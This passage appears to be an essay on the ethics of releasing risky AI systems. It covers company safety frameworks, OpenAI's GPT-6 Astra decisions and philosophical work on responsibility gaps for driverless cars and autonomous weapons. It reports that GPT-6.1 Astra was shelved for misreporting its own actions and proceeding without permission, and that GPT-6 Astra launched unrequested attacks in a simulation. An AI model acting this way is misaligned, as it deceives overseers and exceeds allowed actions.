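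OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits on AI development mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. The proposal doesn't settle how the limits would be enforced, and Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) says that no binding deal exists. A company can propose an agreement or support a law, but it doesn't yet have the option of joining a working agreement instead of releasing its system.

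### What the companies' own rules allow

Without an agreement, each company decides for itself how much weight to give its rivals' behaviour. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees them. When it announced the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

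The clause is stricter than the usual argument from rivals because it applies only after a rival has released something, not when a developer merely expects it to. Its weak point is the test of overall risk. Once Birch has released, Alder's release raises the number of deaths from ten to twelve, and Alder could call that increase small. If "more protective" means better than the rival's safeguards, two companies with this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could go below the other. But a third company with no such rule could release with very weak safeguards, and both would then only have to do better than that.

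Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), so the company may soon replace this text.

Anthropic changed its rules more openly. In its earlier policy, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, explains that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*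 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an analysis, it must compare itself with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and state the benefits of going ahead. It must also describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where it thinks its own contribution to them is limited.

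Much depends on the word "unavoidably", because Birch's ten deaths are unavoidable for Alder only if Alder could not have persuaded Birch to hold back. The duty to report on advocacy helps here, because it requires the company to say what it did to change its rivals' behaviour.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It will delay if it has a significant lead, until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The second promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence about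 its competitors, so uncertainty about them tends to favour going ahead. Evaluators inside every company would reduce that uncertainty.

The Anthropic employee who pushed for the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the company had always kept the right to revise its commitments if others did not adopt similar ones, though he accepts that people could easily have thought it had bound itself. One reader replied in a comment that the policy could have stated that condition directly, and that moving from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was a massive change. The reader is right about the size of the change. However, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the old promise gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

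The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that one company's security measures lose much of their value to society if other companies don't adopt them, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on what others did.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is stricter. A company can sign it to help show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories set criteria in advance for when a systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risks from their model acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The test covers the risks from the signatory's own model, so it seems to leave little room for arguing that a rival's would be just as bad. Alder would have to judge whether its own release was acceptable, and it would be harder to leave ten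 deaths out of that judgment. But companies write their own criteria, and lenient ones could still allow much of the argument about rivals.

### Two decisions about GPT-6

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a version that month that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

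An unrestricted release would not have satisfied premise 1. Most people want the model for writing, programming and other work that doesn't involve breaking into computers, so the restricted version serves nearly the whole purpose of a release and carries much less risk. An unrestricted release would still not have satisfied the premise if a rival had been about to make one, because the restriction limits ordinary users so little that even a small reduction in risk is enough to require it.

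If a developer expects rivals to release a similar tool within months, it has a good reason to give vetted defenders early access to the full version, including its dangerous ability. They can find and repair flaws before attackers get such a tool. This reason doesn't support giving everyone access.

It is harder to compare the restricted release with waiting for better safeguards. That comparison depends on how many attacks get past the filters, which AISI could not measure because it switched them off for its tests. The Critical label is also not enough to determine the marginal risk. It shows that OpenAI's own older models are a poor baseline for cyberattacks, but not whether another company already offered the same ability. OpenAI's strongest case would use evidence about the filters, and a claim about its rivals could not replace that evidence.

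At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, retelling a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the model was better at finishing demanding tasks without help but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

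This decision is easier to defend than the first. GPT-6 Astra was already available and did much of the same work with less deception, so OpenAI had a safer alternative of its own. The displacement argument counted against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, because the release would have moved OpenAI's customers from a better-behaved model to a worse one. Without the release, users lost only the newer model's advantages over GPT-6 Astra, and only for a fairly short time. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions among that month's news.

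OpenAI also had the usual competitive reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It was competing with Anthropic for developers' business, and it announced its decision to hold the model back the day before its annual developer conference. If having a strong rival were enough to justify a release, this one would have been justified. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes holding back models like Astra as part of how the company now paces its releases.

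## Whether an AI system can be judged as an instrument

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. A manager might make these complaints about an employee, but nobody would make them about a drug or a dam. The argument for release has so far relied on the standards for medicines, bridges and cars. Premise 5 is that these standards are also appropriate for AI systems. Its opponents think that a system that makes its own choices needs a different standard, or that releasing such a system is always wrong.

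### A drug, a guard dog and a child soldier

How apt it is to compare an AI system to another source of danger depends on how predictable the system is, whether it chooses whom it harms, and whether it can change its goals.

| | Predictability | Choice of targets | Power to revise ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Poor for one patient, good across thousands | None | None |
| Guard dog | Fairly good after training | Chooses whom to bite | Very little |
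| Child soldier | Poor | Chooses whom to shoot | Some, and growing |

The AI driver is comparable to a drug even though its developer can't say which pedestrians it will kill, because doctors don't know which patients will hallucinate on mefloquine either. The comparison does require a stable rate of harm, which the AI driver has as long as its software and the streets stay much the same. A chatbot may not have one, because fraudsters search for its weaknesses, whereas malaria patients don't try to bring on side effects. A drug doesn't select the people it harms, so the comparison fails for an autonomous weapon, which fires at a man because it has classified him as a target.

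The weapon is more like a guard dog, which sometimes bites the postman but acts on ends that breeding and training gave it. Most people hold the owner responsible. That comparison would fail if the weapon could acquire new ends, since its training would then be a poor guide to what it might do. A child soldier does have some power of this kind, and may shoot the wrong people for reasons of his own. A system without that power is not like him, however complicated its software is. (Arming a child also wrongs the child, which has no clear parallel in today's machines.)

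Simpson and Müller suggest that the power to revise ends is the dividing line. An automated lift does something like weighing reasons when it decides which floor to serve first, but its programmers fixed its ends. They call this a conjecture and say their argument does not depend on it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly holds that a system can have some technical autonomy without raising questions of responsibility. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, puts artificial systems in their own category, as agents that lack full moral agency.

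On this test the AI driver is an instrument. General-purpose models are harder to classify. When GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that nobody had requested in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, it may have kept its assigned goal and chosen a forbidden means, as a dog might dig under a fence. Or training may have given it a goal that nobody intended. Developers shape such a model's goals by training it and can't look them up afterwards, so it is doubtful that they have fixed its goals the way a lift's programmers have. But this is far from showing that the model can reconsider its goals as a teenager can.

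### Sparrow's trilemma

If a system falls between a dog and a person, it may be unclear who answers for what it does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap. The best-known argument against autonomous weapons based on this gap is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error. It kills them perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or because the deaths would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

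- The designers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that responsibility. And a weapon that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer would answer for an artillery shell that landed off target. But an officer who sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets does not control those choices, so it would be unfair to punish her for them.
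- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer in a way that would move them. A machine like that would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then spare nobody, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

Sparrow also holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He argues that respecting the enemy requires at least this, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. If nobody were responsible, courts could not prosecute war crimes, and armies would behave worse. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause, and concludes that using them is unethical.

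Sparrow did not think this applied to the weapons of 2007, which he compared to other long-range weapons. He accepted that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expected armies to drop the requirement because air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Approval may also achieve little if a pilot relies on a computer to tell him which aircraft are hostile.

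The machine may be a better candidate for blame than Sparrow thinks. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues that future military robots could be morally responsible and blameworthy. That would close the responsibility gap for those robots, but it helps little with systems that nobody would yet think of punishing.

### Responsible but not to blame

Simpson and Müller agree that responsibility gaps exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller see no such gap in the case of child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. An adult who gives a learner the car keys and lets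 her drive off alone is likewise negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. On this view, a robot's partial autonomy does not excuse the people who deploy it.

Wood (2024) also argues that in almost every case some human will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies to Sparrow that the officer does have control, because she could have chosen not to activate the weapon.

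These replies show that someone is responsible for the decision to deploy, but they less clearly show that someone is to blame for each wrongful death. Kony is to blame because he armed children in order to kill unjustly, and the adult with the car keys is to blame because he was careless. An officer who uses a well-tested weapon within its limits has neither set out to kill unjustly nor been careless.

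Simpson and Müller accept this consequence. Regulators are to blame for deaths caused by their failure to regulate, engineers for building robots that don't meet the tolerance level, and commanders for using a robot outside its approved conditions. If everyone has met these duties and the robot still kills a civilian, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller call this the "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". Civilian engineering has the same gap. If a once-in-300-years rainstorm brings down a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. The maker of mefloquine can likewise be responsible for its side effects without being to blame for them.

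The gap does not cover everything a robot might do. No defensible tolerance level would let a weapon kill prisoners to save the cost of guarding them, so if anyone could have foreseen the attack that Sparrow describes, somebody is probably to blame for it. If nobody could have foreseen it, the first such attack might fall into the gap, but a second attack, after the army had learned of the problem, would not.

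Whether the gap counts against a release depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose somebody is to blame for 70 of the 100 deaths a year under human driving, and nobody is to blame for the other 30. If the developer takes every proper precaution, all 35 deaths under the AI driver might fall into the gap, or all 15 under the better version. The share of deaths with nobody to blame rises to 100% in both cases, but the number rises only from 30 to 35 with the first system and falls to 15 with the better version. Anyone who wants fewer families to be left with nobody to blame should welcome the better version, while anyone who cares about the share would have to prefer human driving, under which 85 more people die each year.

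*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the responsibility gap can't be resolved "fatalists", and those who think existing institutions can cope with it "deflationists". The driving figures support the deflationist view, at least for systems as safe as the better version.

### Agents without duties

The philosopher Linda Eggert raised several further problems in 2023, focusing on driverless cars and autonomous weapons. She granted that both might save many lives.

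Eggert's first problem is that violating a right usually means breaching a duty, and machines have no duties, so it is unclear how the AI driver could wrong the woman in the dark coat. One answer is that she just had bad luck, as if lightning had struck her, but Eggert thinks this ignores the woman's right not to be killed. Another answer is that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't violate anyone's rights. Programmers could also make the car behave as if it had duties, but it still wouldn't have any.

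Eggert is concerned with harm that nobody can trace to a human breach of duty. A death after a permissible release is such a harm, so it isn't enough to reply that the developer has duties even if the car does not. The distinction between infringing and violating a right helps here. The developer infringes the woman's right by releasing the car, but does not violate it if the release is justified. This account doesn't require the car to have duties. Even if it is unclear how to describe the 15 deaths under the better version, that is a poor reason to accept 100 deaths.

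Eggert's second argument concerns moral receptiveness, her term for the capacity to recognise moral considerations, reason about them and care about getting the answer right. She thinks people owe it to one another not to hand moral decisions to agents that lack it, just as nobody would appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. How much this matters depends on the task. A machine that sorts recycling doesn't need moral receptiveness, but one that sentences criminals might.

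Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, distinguish empirical, practical and moral mistakes. Taking a camera for a gun is an empirical mistake, and reacting a moment too late is a practical one. A moral mistake is a wrong judgement about what to do given the facts, such as how many bystanders' deaths a target justifies. A machine could make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do while being incapable of moral judgement. The AI driver would save most of its 65 lives a year by noticing people sooner and braking in time, so its lack of moral receptiveness matters little. The objection has more force against a weapon that decides how many civilian deaths a target justifies. An army could answer much of the objection by leaving that decision to an officer.

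A third worry is that people could get around a moral rule by having a machine do what they may not do themselves. Most people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. If the pusher's intention is what makes this wrong, a robot without intentions might do nothing wrong by pushing him. Eggert suggests basing the machine's rules on the rights of potential victims, for example by programming a weapon never to kill civilians.

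We can also still judge the intentions of the people who deploy the system. Whoever puts the robot on the bridge plans to use a man's body to stop a trolley, much as someone who trains a dog to attack a neighbour plans the attack. So the developer may not, for example, design the AI driver to steer a runaway lorry into a pedestrian so that his body slows it down, however many lives are at stake. But the objection is no reason to keep a car off the road if it never does such things.

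Still, it is a reason to want records of what a system was doing. Eggert imagines a weapon that destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby. Without knowing what the weapon was aiming at, nobody can tell whether the deaths were a side effect of a justified attack.

### Fewer deaths or better redress

Eggert's remaining argument is about a conflict between reducing harm and being able to redress it. She thinks redress has value in itself and works best when it comes from someone responsible for the wrong. If automation removes that person, this may count against automation. She leaves open how much it counts, which may vary by case. But she holds that preventing rights violations should be the ultimate concern, and that it would seem "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just to have a clearer basis for redress.

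Keeping human drivers for the sake of redress would cause 85 more deaths a year than releasing the better version, and nobody could justify that to the people who would die. The choice is harder when the difference in deaths is smaller. Suppose the developer could fit the better version with a recorder that shows why each crash happened, but the extra processing slows the car's reactions and causes one more death a year. It might be better to accept that death so that she can explain every crash, though this seems hard to justify to the person who dies. Adding the recorder would be much easier to justify if the recordings let engineers remove a fault that kills two people a year.

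### Respect for the people a weapon kills

Some people find it degrading for a machine to kill a human being, however accurate the machine is. Sparrow (2016) tries to explain why in *Robots and respect*, using Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, an attack must be directed at a person as a subject and show an attitude to him that he could recognise. A soldier who shoots an enemy has at least judged that this man is a combatant. Sparrow says that when a robot selects the target, in a sense no one decides whether the man should live or die.

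Sparrow sees a difficulty with this argument, because it treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a means by which an officer kills, the officer may stand in the right relation to the victim. An officer who launches a cruise missile usually can't identify the people it will hit, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow therefore turns to what the use of robots expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt. Convention partly determines what shows contempt, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He admits that relying on convention makes his case weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but he thinks it is enough to support a ban.

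Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. Artillery gunners never see the people they kill, and hardly anyone now thinks this more disrespectful than killing face to face. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow's similarly titled article, calls his distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". Sparrow's use of public opinion also seems uneven. He gives little weight to civilians in a war zone who would prefer robots to soldiers, because the attacking army has forced that choice on them. But they have more at stake than survey respondents at home.

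Skerker and colleagues argue, without relying on convention, that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other side's soldiers and in return gain permission to attack them. A person can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties. A client who lets an accountant read her financial papers has not let him send them to another firm, and a business executive can't hand a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter. On their view, an officer who lets a robot select targets passes on a permission she had no power to transfer. She therefore wrongs the enemy soldiers, as she would if she sent trained dogs or children to kill them. The argument doesn't apply to a rifle, because the soldier holding it selects the target.

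This argument assumes that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill, which McMahan rejects. On his view, a soldier who takes part in an unjust attack can make himself liable to be killed. If that is how he lost his right not to be killed, he didn't have to give it up to anyone in particular, and it matters much less whether a person or a machine selects him as a target.

Skerker and colleagues extend their objection to civilians near a target, arguing that a robot cannot appreciate the value of the lives it weighs against a military gain. This argument is hard to apply to the AI driver, which does not weigh the life of the woman in the dark coat because it has not recognised that she is there.

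### A weapon that never hits the wrong person

Suppose a weapon attacked only enemy combatants who were still fighting, and never made a mistake. Sparrow's trilemma would still formally forbid it, because he requires someone to be responsible for the deaths of enemy soldiers too. But Skerker and colleagues find it mysterious why it should matter that nobody would answer for a mistake that never happens. Their own argument and the objection from respect would still apply in full, because both concern the combatants the weapon is meant to kill.

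An objection that applies even to a perfect weapon may still be outweighed by the weapon's benefits, and Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether theirs is. If careful soldiers would kill 50 civilians a month and the weapon would kill none, a ban would put enemy soldiers' claim to be killed only by humans ahead of 50 civilian lives a month. A strict defender of Nagel's view could accept that, but most people who think rights can sometimes be overridden would find that difficult.

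Sparrow argues that weapons that make mistakes must do more than improve on human performance, and that the relevant standard is arguably perfection. A soldier who deliberately or carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. Perfection is the right standard for deliberate and careless killing, since soldiers can refrain from both. But a careful soldier may still mistake a ladder for a gun, and most people would call that a tragedy rather than a crime. A well-tested robot's errors seem closer to the careful soldier's. If so, the robot must do at least as well as soldiers who take due care.

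Like Simpson and Müller, Sparrow thinks robots might meet a high standard where there are few civilians or the targets are easy to recognise. He thinks they are unlikely to meet it against insurgents in cities for the foreseeable future. A very safe weapon would resolve this objection and the worry about redress, but not an objection to any killing by machines.

### What a developer owes the victims

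A permissible release will still kill some people who had a right not to be killed, and there may be nobody to blame. Their families can still ask for compensation, which doesn't depend on blame. Eggert points out that a duty to pay can come from causing the harm or benefiting from the activity, and that people could accept responsibility in advance as a condition of using a system. The developer of the AI driver should agree to pay before the first death, when she can't yet argue about whose fault it was.

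This works only if the family can find someone to pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that some AI agents may have no identifiable owner, and suggests finding ways to hold accountable either the agent or an entity associated with it. A company that runs agents for its customers could take a simpler precaution by refusing to run an agent unless a named person or firm has insured it.

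Families also deserve an explanation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four kinds of responsibility gap, and two of them are failures to explain. In one, the people involved can't say why a decision was made. In the other, public bodies give citizens no account of it. The family of the woman in the dark coat could ask why the car didn't brake. Engineers may be able to answer only partly, if they can't trace how the software classified her. The family could also ask what the developer knew about dark clothing, which safer options she rejected, and why she released the car anyway. The developer can always answer those questions, because the decision was hers, and her answers would give the relatives much of what Sparrow says they are entitled to.

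After the first deaths, the developer also has to decide whether to correct the system or withdraw it. Suppose she discovers that the AI driver misreads people with a particular way of walking, a fault that each year kills ten of the 1,000 residents who walk that way. Withdrawing every car for a month while engineers fix the software would cause about five extra deaths, because human drivers would take over, while the fault kills about one person a month. Total withdrawal would therefore increase deaths, but changing nothing would leave a small group facing 200 times the risk they faced from human drivers. She should warn those residents at once and, until the repair is ready, either slow the cars down or have people take over the driving on the streets where those residents usually walk.

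If the fault killed 200 people a year across the city, she would have to withdraw the cars immediately, since human drivers kill only 100. She would also have to replace the first version once the better one was ready, because each further year on the old software would lead to 20 avoidable deaths. Until then, she might truthfully have said that nothing safer was available.

A developer who has published a model's weights can compensate the first victims of a fault and explain what went wrong, but she can't recall the copies, so the fault can keep hurting others after she has found it. She therefore needs stronger evidence that the remaining risk is low before she publishes the weights than she would need for a system she could switch off.
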